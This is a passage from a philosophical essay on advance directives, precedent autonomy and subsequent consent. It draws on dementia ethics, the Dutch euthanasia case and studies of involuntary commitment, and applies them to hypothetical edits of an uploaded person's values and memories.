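Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for precedent autonomy in *Life's Dominion* (1993). His example was Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had visited and written about. Margo read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted much the same picture at every art class. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, quote the student's remark that Margo was "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known".

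Dworkin then supposes that years earlier, while competent, Margo had asked in a signed document that, if she developed Alzheimer's, doctors not treat any other life-threatening illness. Now she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He argues that curing her would violate her autonomy and wouldn't be in her interests, however happy she is.

The argument depends on two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in living well by one's own standards, which might involve close friendships, honest work or loyalty to a faith. The two can conflict, as when someone gives up months of pleasant evenings to nurse a dying friend. Dworkin thinks critical interests should take priority when they conflict with experiential ones. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so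 she can't replace the critical interests she had when she signed, and they still count. Her enjoyment of painting is only an experiential interest.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a patient's interests depend on what she can experience and understand now. Privacy and dignity matter to most adults, but Dresser calls it nonsense to say that they affect the welfare of somebody who can no longer grasp them. On this view, the antibiotics would prolong a life that Margo likes. Dresser also points out that people may base a directive on mistaken ideas of what dementia will be like.

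False predictions of misery are a good reason to discount some directives, but not every directive predicts misery. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that being happy with the Teletubbies would be the "culmination" of the horror for him. Ana could likewise object to the devotion edit because it would make her love her work, and the company wouldn't answer that objection by assuring her that she will love it.

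Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that critical interests matter but thinks many dementia patients still have new ones. In her 1999 account, a person who values something must be able to say roughly why it is good and accept that they could be wrong, but they don't need a view of their whole life. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this, and she thinks we should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. She later required only that a person care about something in a steady way. In her view, former values matter again only when a person has lost even that ability.

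Andrew Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves*, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), describes an odd consequence of Jaworska's view. In its example, Ms Bell used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family, but at 85, with dementia, she happily gives them to neighbours. On Jaworska's view, her old wish no longer bears on her interests, because she still cares about other things, such as making people happy. But if she cares about nothing at 88, her old wish counts again, and she has an interest in passing on heirlooms that her family let her give away three years before.

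Franklin-Hall looks at each value separately. He asks whether the person is "answerable" for no longer holding it, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. To be answerable, she must still be able to understand and appreciate the reasons for her old view. Don, for example, wanted to be a bachelor for life and is now a contented husband and father. He finds his younger self alien but can still see why bachelorhood appealed to him, so his present values have replaced the old ones. Mr O'Connor was a devout man who thought it wrong to hasten death. Alzheimer's wore away the reasoning behind his beliefs, and since losing his wife he says he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his old convictions, he never revised them, and they remain as what Franklin-Hall calls enduring interests. These count alongside what he cares about now but don't automatically outweigh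 it.

Where the old and new concerns conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person just before the illness, watching her later self with sympathy and knowing that she is about to become her. After watching her later self in the art class for an afternoon, competent Margo might tear up the directive, or she might recoil and confirm it. This test is better than relying on the directive alone because it lets her respond to facts she didn't have when she signed. But it tests what would be good for her, and Franklin-Hall sets aside whether she has a right to decide even if her choice would be bad for her.

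The account has a gap when applied to edits. Devoted Ana could explain why she used to dread the devotion edit. She therefore seems to be answerable for her new values, so her old ones would lapse, even though she did nothing to change them. Franklin-Hall accepts something like this for a woman who forgets her entire past in an accident but can still think clearly, and he explicitly leaves manipulation aside. A careful editor would exploit the gap by changing what Ana loves and leaving her understanding intact. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that the dementia patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The remark fits an unauthorised edit at least as well. The natural repair is to say that Ana hasn't revised a value if somebody else removed it without her permission, whether or not she still understands it.

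### The Dutch dementia case

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs Cornel was determined to avoid that. After Mrs Cornel was diagnosed in 2012, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still "somewhat competent". In 2015 she revised it to ask for euthanasia when she considered the time right. Buijsen writes in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that this wording became the main difficulty, because she had lost the ability to choose the time before anybody acted.

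She entered a nursing home in March 2016. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband, and by day she cried a lot. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, she never said yes, and once she answered that this would be going too far. Arends consulted two independent doctors, the family and the treatment team, who agreed that she was suffering unbearably. One doctor who saw her remembered her as cheerful.

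On the day of the lethal injection, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. When Mrs Cornel half rose during the injection, her family held her down and Arends gave her the rest of the dose.

The euthanasia review committee found that the two versions of the directive conflicted, and that Arends should have stopped when Mrs Cornel moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, and a higher board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors charged her with ending a life on request or, alternatively, murder, the first such prosecution since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The district court acquitted her in 2019. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had to choose the moment herself, her directive would only have announced a later request and served no purpose of its own. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and quashed the warning.

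The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia after advanced dementia has left the patient unable to form and express her will. The request must cover that situation, but the doctor may interpret it in light of other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues instead of one. If the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition isn't the one she described, the doctor may have to refuse. Otherwise, Buijsen explains, what she says after losing the ability to form a will on the matter doesn't automatically withdraw the request. The court also allowed doctors to give a sedative beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

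This is much weaker than Dworkin's view. Margo isn't suffering, so a Dutch doctor could not end her life, whatever she had signed. Mrs Cornel's case is also a poor test of precedent autonomy because, as Wijsbek and Nys point out, her earlier wishes and her present suffering both favoured what Arends did. They support the ruling, but admit that killing a conscious woman who doesn't know it is happening "smacks of murder". They also distinguish killing from withholding treatment. No patient has a right to be killed by a doctor, so a doctor who declines euthanasia doesn't violate her autonomy, but one who treats her against her directive does.

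Buijsen thinks the court defended its reading badly. The court relied on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioned fundamental rights, although European human rights law requires states to protect vulnerable people who can't decide freely about their own deaths. On a literal reading of the statute, only a patient in a deep coma can no longer express her will.

The review committees relaxed four parts of their guidance for doctors in November 2020 in response to the ruling, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). Euthanasia based on a written directive has stayed rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia for dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which only 14 relied on a written directive. The RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees' annual report, records 499 notifications for dementia that year, 492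 of them involving patients who were still competent. The committees assessed eleven cases in 2025 in which a directive replaced a spoken request.

Belgium has been discussing whether to extend its euthanasia law to dementia. INTERDEM's *Changing the law on euthanasia to include dementia, or not?* (2026) describes a Flemish conference that February where people argued about the "then self" and the "now self". If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks for a steak, should the staff refuse? I suspect most people would serve the steak. They might hesitate if he had avoided meat for religious reasons and his family were at the table, which suggests that his old values still matter.

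After a devotion edit, Ana could form and express her will, and she would be happy, so she would meet neither of the main conditions in the Dutch ruling.

### A different person, or the same person with different values

There are two separate reasons to doubt that an earlier decision binds someone after a lasting change. The person who made the decision may no longer exist, in which case she had no more right to decide for the patient than for a neighbour. Or she may still exist but have come to want something else.

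Allen Buchanan examined the first possibility in *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988), drawing on Derek Parfit's work. For Parfit, a person's survival consists in an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs, character traits and other psychological links from one day to the next. If dementia breaks enough of these links, the woman in the nursing home may not be the person who signed the directive.

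Buchanan thinks the objection that the signer no longer exists rarely defeats a directive. He argues that survival should not require very many psychological links, since people still own their houses and owe their debts after enormous changes. If an illness destroys so much that the signer is gone, the remaining patient has probably lost the abilities that make someone a person, so there is no second person whose rights compete with the directive. The objection works only where the illness ends one person and leaves another, which brain disease seldom does.

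Wijsbek and Nys reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think Mrs Cornel was probably no longer a person by the end but was still the same human being, because a human being's identity over time is biological. When she wrote her directive, she was worried about what would happen to that human being. Delaere, however, in *Practical Identity*, accepts Ulysses contracts for recurrent psychosis but finds no argument that justifies following directives in severe Alzheimer's.

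The biological answer does not apply to Ana, who has no organism. Psychological links are all she has, and nearly all of them would survive the devotion edit. She would keep her memories, sense of humour and knowledge of the archive, and only her loyalties would change. By Parfit's standard she would be the same person.

But an editor could produce the case that Buchanan thought rare by replacing most of Ana's memories and character, leaving a competent stranger. Ana's instructions would then not count as the stranger's consent, because the stranger never gave any. It would be perverse if the company could escape Ana's instructions by damaging her more. The first objection doesn't help the company much, though, because if the stranger isn't Ana, the company has destroyed Ana, and anyone holding a saved copy has a strong reason to bring her back.

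The second objection is harder, and Parfit's story of the young Russian nobleman in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why. The nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

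The wife may well feel that the man asking can't release her from her promise, because she made it to somebody else. Taken literally, this is false, since her husband has the same memories, debts and marriage. Because he is the same man, he was planning his own life when he was young and had some right to bind himself, but he is also the person she promised and can normally release her now. Both the younger and the older man can say that it is his land and his life, so even a good theory of personal identity won't settle whose wishes she should follow.

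Franklin-Hall's account implies that the older man's wishes should prevail. People often let their ideals fade without deciding to, but he can still understand socialism, so he is responsible for having drifted away from it. This seems right where only his own interests are concerned, though the peasants might reasonably object.

Suppose instead that some neighbouring landowners drug the nobleman and operate on his brain, and he wakes up a conservative. He is still the same man, and he asks his wife just as calmly to revoke the document, but now she has a much better reason to refuse. Den Hartogh contrasts dementia with the conversion of Saul, who became Paul and gave up his old values. Wijsbek and Nys add that what matters is that Paul actively revoked those values, and didn't merely find himself with new ones, which is what happened to the nobleman.

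### A standing order to restore

Ana can take a precaution that the nobleman couldn't. She signs an order that if anyone edits her without her authority, a technician must stop the edited Ana and run the most recent copy saved before the edit, whatever the edited Ana says. The company then makes her devoted without asking her. Her lawyer finds out and presents the order, and devoted Ana begs the technician to leave her alone.

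The case for restoring Ana is that it would rescue her from an edit she never agreed to, and that she refuses only because of that edit. Her earlier order would give her back her own life, whereas a dementia directive can at best end or limit a life the signer didn't want. Following the order would also deter the company, which would gain nothing from editing people if technicians reliably undid the edits. Like Odysseus's instructions to his crew, the order protects values she already had when she gave it.

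But devoted Ana is conscious, calm and competent, and she says no. If an edit needs valid consent, restoring her looks like a second unconsented edit. Her earlier permission may not help, because if Sun's view extends to minds, her refusal withdraws that permission. The fact that someone else gave her the values behind her refusal isn't enough to dismiss it, since people also get values from their parents. Besides changing her values, restoration stops the Ana who is pleading against it and starts an earlier version who doesn't remember the plea. Devoted Ana might fairly call this a killing if nobody ever runs her again.

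Wijsbek and Nys's distinction between killing and withholding treatment helps the technician only a little. Because the order asks her to act, it could permit her to restore Ana but couldn't oblige her to. Ana could try to avoid this problem by rewriting the order as a refusal to let anyone run an edited version of her. That sounds like declining life support, but a host keeps every uploaded person running from moment to moment, so the company could describe almost any killing as an end to treatment.

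How strong each side is depends a great deal on how long ago the edit happened. If the lawyer arrives after an hour, the technician should restore Ana. Restoration would delete an hour of experience. Patients who take midazolam, the sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee, often can't remember conversations they had under it, and nobody thinks that somebody has died when this happens. Devoted Ana's plea is sincere, but nearly everything in her that supports it comes from the company.

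After a year, devoted Ana has made friends and learned Portuguese. A technician could try to reverse the edit and keep her memories, so that she would lose much less than through restoration. On the first day this might have been fairly easy, because comparing the edited file with the saved one would have shown exactly what the company had changed. A year later, ordinary learning has altered the file in millions of other places, and some of her friendships may depend on the devotion. Reversal is still an edit that she refuses, but it is easier to defend than restoration because she would remember the year and could keep whatever she still valued in it.

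After twenty years the rescue looks very different. Devoted Ana has a husband and a body of work, and she has lived with her new values for far longer than the company took to install them. The woman who woke from the saved copy would find her sister twenty years older and might not recognise her own job. A similar difference arises when kidnappers take a boy at the age of four. If the police find him within the hour, they carry him home, even if he is screaming for the man who gave him sweets. If they find him at 24 and he loves the couple who raised him, they should arrest the couple, but nobody would suggest wiping his memory back to the age of four. The kidnapping was just as wrong in both cases, but by 24 he has a life of his own that the wipe would take from him.

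Suppose, as in Franklin-Hall's imagined meeting, that the original Ana could see her twenty-year-older self, sympathise with her, and know that she was about to take her place. She might still demand to go back. She might also let the marriage stand and ask only that someone look after what she used to love, for instance by paying for her sister's care. When she signed the order she was probably thinking of an hour or a week, so it is weak evidence of what she would want after twenty years. She could make it better evidence by stating how long it lasts.

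Another option after twenty years is to run the saved copy without killing devoted Ana. Someone would live by the original values again, but two women would then claim the same name and bank account. After only an hour, this would be a bad solution, because the company would keep the devoted worker it had made.

A restoration order that weakens with time gives the company a reason to hide the edit for as long as it can. The company's liability should therefore grow as the power to restore shrinks. A company that concealed an edit for twenty years should at least have to pay for running both women on a host that neither of them fears.

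### Whether the order binds every copy

Suppose Ana signs the order on Monday and has herself copied on Tuesday. Two women now remember signing it. On Parfit's account, neither is strictly identical to Monday's Ana, since they are two people and she was one, but each has everything that matters in ordinary survival. It would be strange if the copying cancelled all her commitments, because anyone could then escape her debts by making two copies of herself and deleting the original.

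It would be equally strange if copying a person multiplied her commitments. What each copy inherits depends on what the commitment was for. If Ana owed her sister £1,000 before she was copied, the copies owe the sister £1,000 between them, not £2,000. But a promise to keep a secret binds every copy, because it is worthless unless they all keep it.

The order to restore protects the person it applies to, so each copy should start with its protection and be free to cancel it for herself while she is still unedited. If one copy cancels the order, the other is still covered. One copy also cannot authorise an edit to the other, or insist on restoring her after she has validly agreed to an edit, because each now has her own mind to protect, even though they share a past. A copy saved on Sunday and first run on Thursday never signed the order, so somebody should ask whether she wants it before assuming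 that she does.

The argument for restoration fails if the company copies Ana's file, makes the copy devoted before running it, and leaves the original unchanged. The copy remembers signing the order, and in a sense someone has edited her, but she has never been awake with the old values. The woman who has them still works in the archive. Restoring the copy would delete a contented person and produce a second unedited Ana. The company has wronged the original by using her mind without permission, and it has arguably wronged the copy by making her for its own purposes. Neither wrong gives the technician a good reason to delete the copy while she is asking to live.

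## Approval given after the edit

Suppose a technician pauses Ana to repair some damaged data. While she is paused, the technician notices what causes her dread of phoning strangers and removes it without asking her. Ana wakes, phones a library, and only afterwards wonders why the call was so easy. The technician tells her exactly what happened, and she says she doesn't mind. Unlike the devotion edit, this one hardly changed the judgement behind her answer, so if her consent is flawed, it is because it came too late.

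Whether approval comes before or after an edit matters a great deal to the company hosting the upload. If later approval counts as much as earlier consent, a company that is good at predicting its customers' reactions can edit them without asking first.

### Dworkin's wager and Carter's rule

The idea that later approval could justify an act began with children. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) asks what entitles parents to restrict a child for the child's own good. Children struggle to wait and often misjudge their own interests, so parents may stop them from doing themselves lasting harm. This power is limited by the requirement that the child should eventually see that the parents were right. Dworkin calls it "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. The consent is future-oriented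 because it depends on what the child will come to welcome.

Dworkin doesn't extend the wager to adults. He distrusts philosophers who say that forcing a grown man to do what he would do if he were fully rational isn't really interfering with him. He asks instead what restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a sort of insurance against their own worst decisions. They might accept a compulsory waiting period before suicide because they know depression and fear can be temporary. He thinks people are more reluctant to agree when the dispute is about values. Most of us would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believed he would float upwards, because he has a fact wrong. A driver who knows the risks but hates fastening his seat belt only gives convenience a strange weight, though he might admit that after a crash. Lonely Ana has no facts wrong either, and it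 is hard to imagine rational people insuring themselves against loneliness by letting a host make them devoted.

Carter (1974), in *A justification of paternalism*, applied the idea to adults. Under her rule, interfering with someone for their own good is justified only if they consent before or afterwards, or would consent if they knew the relevant facts and had corrected any logical mistakes. Consent is also enough, unless it rests on such a mistake or on missing information, or somebody got it by "warping" the person's preferences. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, allowed later consent to be either explicit or just a disposition to say yes if asked or told something relevant. So the technician might not need to tell Ana about the phone edit, as long as she would have approved of it.

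### Whether consent can arrive late

Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, replied that a person who can give up a right still has it until she does. Ana hadn't given hers up on Monday, when the technician made the edit. If her approval on Tuesday could remove the duty the technician had on Monday, the present would seem to change the past. Chwang reports in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) that Van De Veer found this "surpassingly mysterious".

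The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff compares later consent to an owner's later approval of a theft, which doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, agrees and adds that a right is supposed to protect its holder before anyone acts. If the technician could edit first and then wait to see whether Ana objected, her right would never prevent an edit and would only determine whether the technician owed her an apology.

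Chwang defends later consent by comparing it with earlier consent, which everyone accepts can make an act permissible. He argues that if each objection to later consent applies equally to earlier consent, none of them can show that later consent is powerless.

Chwang begins with the familiar point that being glad of something isn't the same as consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You are glad the bag is gone, but you can still ask the prankster to pay for it. He thinks consent requires an attitude of not minding, which means giving up any claim to press charges or demand compensation. Someone can easily have that attitude after the event. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't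 mind, and he said so.

This shows that people can stop minding something once it has happened, but it is less clear that this has the same effect as consenting beforehand. If a landlord waives December's rent in November, the tenant owes nothing in December, but if the landlord waives it in January, the tenant has still missed a payment that was due.

Van De Veer also objected that later consent depends on luck. In Ana's case, a disk failure might erase her before anyone asks whether she approves. Chwang answers that we can judge acts either by the facts or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Suppose someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation. If we judge by the facts, the surgeon had no consent, so bad luck can undermine earlier consent too. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did a technician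 who had excellent reason to expect Ana's approval. The objection works only if we judge earlier consent by expectations and later consent by facts.

The reply is clever, but the two cases still differ. The surgeon could have discovered the trick by talking to the patient, whereas checking on Monday could not have revealed a consent that Ana hadn't yet given. Chwang also admits that if we judge by expectations, the expectation of consent is what justifies the edit, and the consent itself adds nothing. If lightning strikes, the technician will have acted permissibly even though Ana never consented. This is very close to appealing to what she would have said, one of the "potentially less reputable" justifications that Chwang hoped later consent could replace.

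Kasachkoff's other objection is about people who keep changing their minds. If Ana is grateful for the phone edit in May and regrets it in June, it isn't obvious which response determines whether the technician acted rightly, or how many times the verdict can change. Chwang points out that a patient can also say yes, then no, then yes again before an operation. He gives three replies to the suggestion that the last word before the operation counts. There may be no last word, if someone switches half a second before, a quarter of a second before, and so on. The last word may also be a bad one, if the patient said no while sober and then yes while drunk. And a defender of later consent could adopt a matching rule that counts the first word after the act.

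The second reply shows that the last word must come from somebody with capacity, which doctors already require. The third is awkward for edits, because Ana gives her first word when she knows least about how the edit has turned out. Waiting for a better-informed answer may take a very long time, since an uploaded person could still be changing her mind in two hundred years. Before an edit, the technician can act on a single valid answer. Chwang accepts that later consent gives a careful person much more to consider, but he thinks that is appropriate.

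### The new nose

Sun describes a man who breaks his nose and agrees to surgery to make it work again. The surgeon asks whether he would like some cosmetic work as well, and he clearly says no. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The man wakes up, loves his new nose, and says he would have consented if he had known how it would look. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged the man, and most people will probably agree.

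Chwang could say that this patient is merely glad, and that gladness isn't consent. So Sun changes the story so that the patient is upset when he sees his nose, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. By Chwang's definition, he has then consented, which would mean the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds that implausible. It would also be odd to tell the patient in the first year that the surgeon had wronged him and in the fourth year that nothing wrong had ever happened.

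Chwang faces a worse version of the problem with Don Juan, who has sex with women despite their refusal, justifiably expecting them to change their attitude later. Chwang first suggests that if a woman really did come to not mind, then "arguably" Don Juan was permitted to do it. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that Don Juan acted wrongly, and explains this by a special rule that a refusal can outweigh consent given at another time when something as intimate as sex is at stake. The rule also protects a woman who agreed yesterday and refuses today. Someone who agreed to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and has second thoughts the next day has a weaker claim to back out.

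This concession matters for edits because what a person loves is at least as intimate as her body. If Ana refuses an edit on Monday and the company makes it anyway, Chwang's own rule gives us a good reason to ignore her approval on Tuesday. She never had the chance to refuse some edits, such as the phone edit, but the technician could have woken her and asked. Guessing instead saved only a few minutes and risked giving her an edit she would have hated.

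Sometimes there is no time to ask for consent. Chwang's best example comes from Mill, who thought an officer could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Chwang says the man's later consent explains this well. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* says instead that the officer was right to seize the man even if he is furious afterwards, so long as nobody knew beforehand that he would object. His anger only makes it wrong to keep holding him. This seems the better explanation, since the officer had to act before learning whether the man knew the bridge was unsafe. Similarly, if damage spreading through Ana's file would kill her within a minute, the technician could cut out the affected memories to save her, and it would be strange if her later complaint made the rescue wrong.

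### Permitting, forgiving and showing a benefit

When Ana says "I don't mind" about the phone edit, her words can be read in three ways. She might be permitting the edit, in which case the technician did nothing wrong and owes no apology. She might be forgiving it, which means the technician did wrong her, but she won't hold it against them or ask for compensation. Or she might be giving evidence that the edit was good for her, as a customer does in a review.

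Benefiting from an act is different from forgiving it. The owner of the scorpion-infested bag benefited from the prank but still wants the money, and someone can forgive a drunk driver without having gained anything from the crash. Chwang wonders whether later consent might simply be forgiveness. His reason is that you can't forgive your brother's betrayal and also sue him for it, though he admits that some people disagree. But if Ana is forgiving the technician, this counts against Chwang, because only wrongs can be forgiven.

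The distinction affects what the technician's employer should do. If Ana had permitted the edit, the employer would have no reason to act. If she has only forgiven it, the employer should still consider firing the technician, because someone who edits sleeping customers on a whim may next do it to a customer who doesn't forgive it. If the edit merely turned out well, the company has learned something about phone anxiety that it can tell customers when asking for their consent.

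Her answer can also govern what happens next. If she likes being able to ring Lisbon, the technician mustn't put the dread back without asking her. If she says she feels unlike herself and wants it back, the technician should restore it. In both cases she is consenting or refusing to consent to something that hasn't happened yet, so the timing raises no puzzle. This may be partly why later consent seems more powerful than it is. Patients and children who approve of what others did to them are often also agreeing to let the treatment or the rules continue.

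### Expecting to be glad

If Ana can predict that she will be glad of the devotion edit, that might still be a reason to agree to it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless example in which this kind of reasoning seems perfectly good. One night she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work.

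Then she imagines a deaf baby, Stevie, whose parents can hear. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk. But the parents have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their lives and characters, and who don't wish they had been cured as babies. If Stevie grows up deaf, he will probably be happy, and his parents will love him as he is. They will be glad they chose against the implant, so by the same reasoning they should choose against it. Harman thinks this reasoning is flawed. A fourteen-year-old girl could argue in the same way that she should have a baby now, since she would love the child and wouldn't wish the child had never been born. Someone who dislikes authority could argue that he should join the army reserves, because the army would teach him to respect authority and he would then value the change.

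Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness is unreasonable, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices it causes them to make. The teenager's love for her child would be entirely reasonable. Yet the argument must fail at least sometimes, because it can support both options. If Stevie's parents choose the implant, they will love the hearing boy he becomes and be glad of that choice too.

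The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what is good. According to the principle, she should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If Ana knows that she will reasonably be 70% confident of something tomorrow, and will be at least as well informed then, she should treat her future self as an expert and be 70% confident today.

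Desires work differently. Harman holds that people can reasonably prefer to have the traits that shaped their characters, even if those traits leave them worse off. A mother's preference for her actual child depends on loving him, and she can't love him before he exists. Her later self isn't an expert reporting a fact that her earlier self missed. The same would be true of devoted Ana even if her gladness were reasonable, and how she came by it gives some reason to doubt that it is.

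Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) considers the same reasoning when people use it on somebody else's behalf, which is closer to what a host would do. Howard doesn't share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, and uses a less disputed example. An old French circus clown, one of the Fratellini family, recalled on television that his father, "bless him," had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father presumably loved being a clown himself and might well have predicted this gratitude, but he still shouldn't have broken the boy's legs.

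Howard thinks the mistake is to look at only one future. The father should also have asked how his son would feel about keeping his legs intact. In the example of the paper and the film, Harman's gladness didn't make working the right choice. She had other reasons to work, such as a deadline, and the gladness only helped her notice them.

Comparing futures works well for Ana's craving edit. Without the edit, she will probably be sorry on Saturday morning, as she usually is, and if the edit goes well she will be glad. For the devotion edit, the comparison may not settle anything. Devoted Ana will be glad that she agreed, but unedited Ana might join a choir, make two friends there, and be horrified at how close she came to signing. Asking who would be gladder doesn't help, because the company can make devoted Ana gladder, just as it could raise her score under Pettigrew's weighting.

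### What patients say after involuntary admission

Psychiatrists have tested something like Dworkin's wager on adults. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment, under which doctors may commit patients whom they can expect to be grateful later. Researchers have since asked committed patients whether they are grateful.

For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), William Gardner, Charles Lidz and colleagues interviewed patients soon after admission to two American psychiatric hospitals, and interviewed 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. About half of those who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital later said they had needed it. But their views about how much others had coerced them hardly changed, and the coerced patients didn't seem grateful.

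*Patients' Views of Involuntary Hospital Admission After 1 and 3 Months* (2010) reports a much larger study in eleven European countries. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission and reached 1,613 of them three months later. The share who thought their admission had been right ranged across countries from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three months.

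In an earlier English study, *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation* (2009), Priebe and colleagues found less approval. Only 40% of the patients they interviewed after a year thought the original admission was justified. They had interviewed about half of the 1,570 eligible patients in the first week and only about half of those a year later, so they had final answers from roughly a quarter of those eligible. The true figure could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the missing patients approved, to about 85%, if all of them did, though they probably weren't unanimous. It is hard to say which way the missing answers skew the result, because people who are angry with a hospital may be less willing to talk to researchers, but so may people who have recovered and want to forget the admission.

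The answers are still useful evidence about benefit. Recovered patients usually judge by their old values again, and the large number who still object suggests that patients feel able to say so. The differences between countries are also worth studying, because better laws or kinder wards may explain some of them.

These approval rates are weak support for the thank-you theory. Even in the country with the highest rate, about one patient in seven didn't agree after three months that the admission had been right, and in the country with the lowest, more than half didn't. If later gratitude were the justification for commitment, doctors would have had no justification in those cases, and they couldn't have known in advance which patients would thank them. Agreeing that an admission was right is also different from permitting it. A patient may think her doctors were right to override her because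 she was in danger, but that is a judgement about her situation and doesn't waive any of her rights.

### Approving the loss of a memory

Patients occasionally wake during an operation. An anaesthetist who notices could give the patient a drug that stops her from remembering it. If a nurse asks the patient the next day how the operation went, she will sincerely say that it went fine, but she can't approve of the minutes she was awake because she doesn't know about them.

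A memory edit could put Ana in the same position. Suppose the company deletes her memory of a bitter quarrel with her sister without asking her, and she is cheerful for the next month. Her silence isn't consent, even on Chwang's generous view of later consent. The company might say that she obviously doesn't mind, but as Chwang notes, having no attitude to something is different from not minding it. Carter's rule is less clear, because if Ana would approve if she were told, the company might claim that she already has the disposition that counts as consent.

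Suppose the company tells Ana it has removed a painful memory, and she thanks it. She is sincere, but she has approved only the company's description of the edit. The memory could be of the quarrel or of the day she found out the company was reading her letters. She would need to know which one was removed before her approval could count as informed.

The company could give Ana a full written account of the quarrel. This would help, although reading that she shouted at her sister isn't the same as remembering why she was so angry. It would also undo some of the edit, because she would know about the quarrel again, even if she had been happier not knowing. A more detailed account would make her approval better informed, but it may also undo more of the edit she is being asked to approve.

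The philosopher Peter Gardner objected that adults remember their schooldays too fondly, and so approve too readily of what their elders made them do. Chwang replies that people look forward with the same bias. He adds that if someone remembers more at one time than at another, her attitude when she remembers more should perhaps count for more. Ana remembers more before a memory edit than after it. The later Ana knows what it is like to live without the memory, which the earlier Ana could only guess. Neither can compare the two states directly, but only the earlier Ana knows from her own memory what she would be losing, which is a strong reason to ask her first.

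Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, would leave most of these choices to the person whose memory it is, provided she doesn't harm other people, or herself in certain ways, and has no duty to keep the memory. They also discuss how editing a memory can affect truthfulness, self-knowledge and the ability to react appropriately to moral matters. Without her memory of the quarrel, Ana might lend her sister money again, having forgotten what happened the last time. She would also be a poor judge of whether the edit had damaged her self-knowledge, because she would have to rely on that self-knowledge to find out.

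Other people would often notice the change first. Ana's sister still remembers the quarrel, and may be hurt when Ana rings on Sunday as if nothing had happened. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns that memory edits which ignore a person's social life may leave her unable to build and maintain her identity for herself. The sister could tell Ana her side of the story, but Ana no longer remembers the quarrel and would have to rely on her sister's account.

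Later approval is more convincing when little depends on the missing memory. If the technician accidentally deletes a dull afternoon of cataloguing and shows Ana the log, she can sensibly say that she doesn't miss it. But if she spent that afternoon watching the company mistreat another uploaded person, and promised that person she would testify, her approval is much less convincing. She can forgive the technician for what the edit did to her, but only the other person can release her from the promise.

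## Adaptive preferences

People can come to like a bad situation without anyone editing them. A prisoner may stop thinking about life outside, and a wife who has never had money of her own may stop wanting any. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes because of the limits on what she can have. An operator that confines uploaded people could point to their adaptive preferences as proof that they are happy where they are. It could also offer to edit these people so that they become happy sooner.

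### The fox and the grapes

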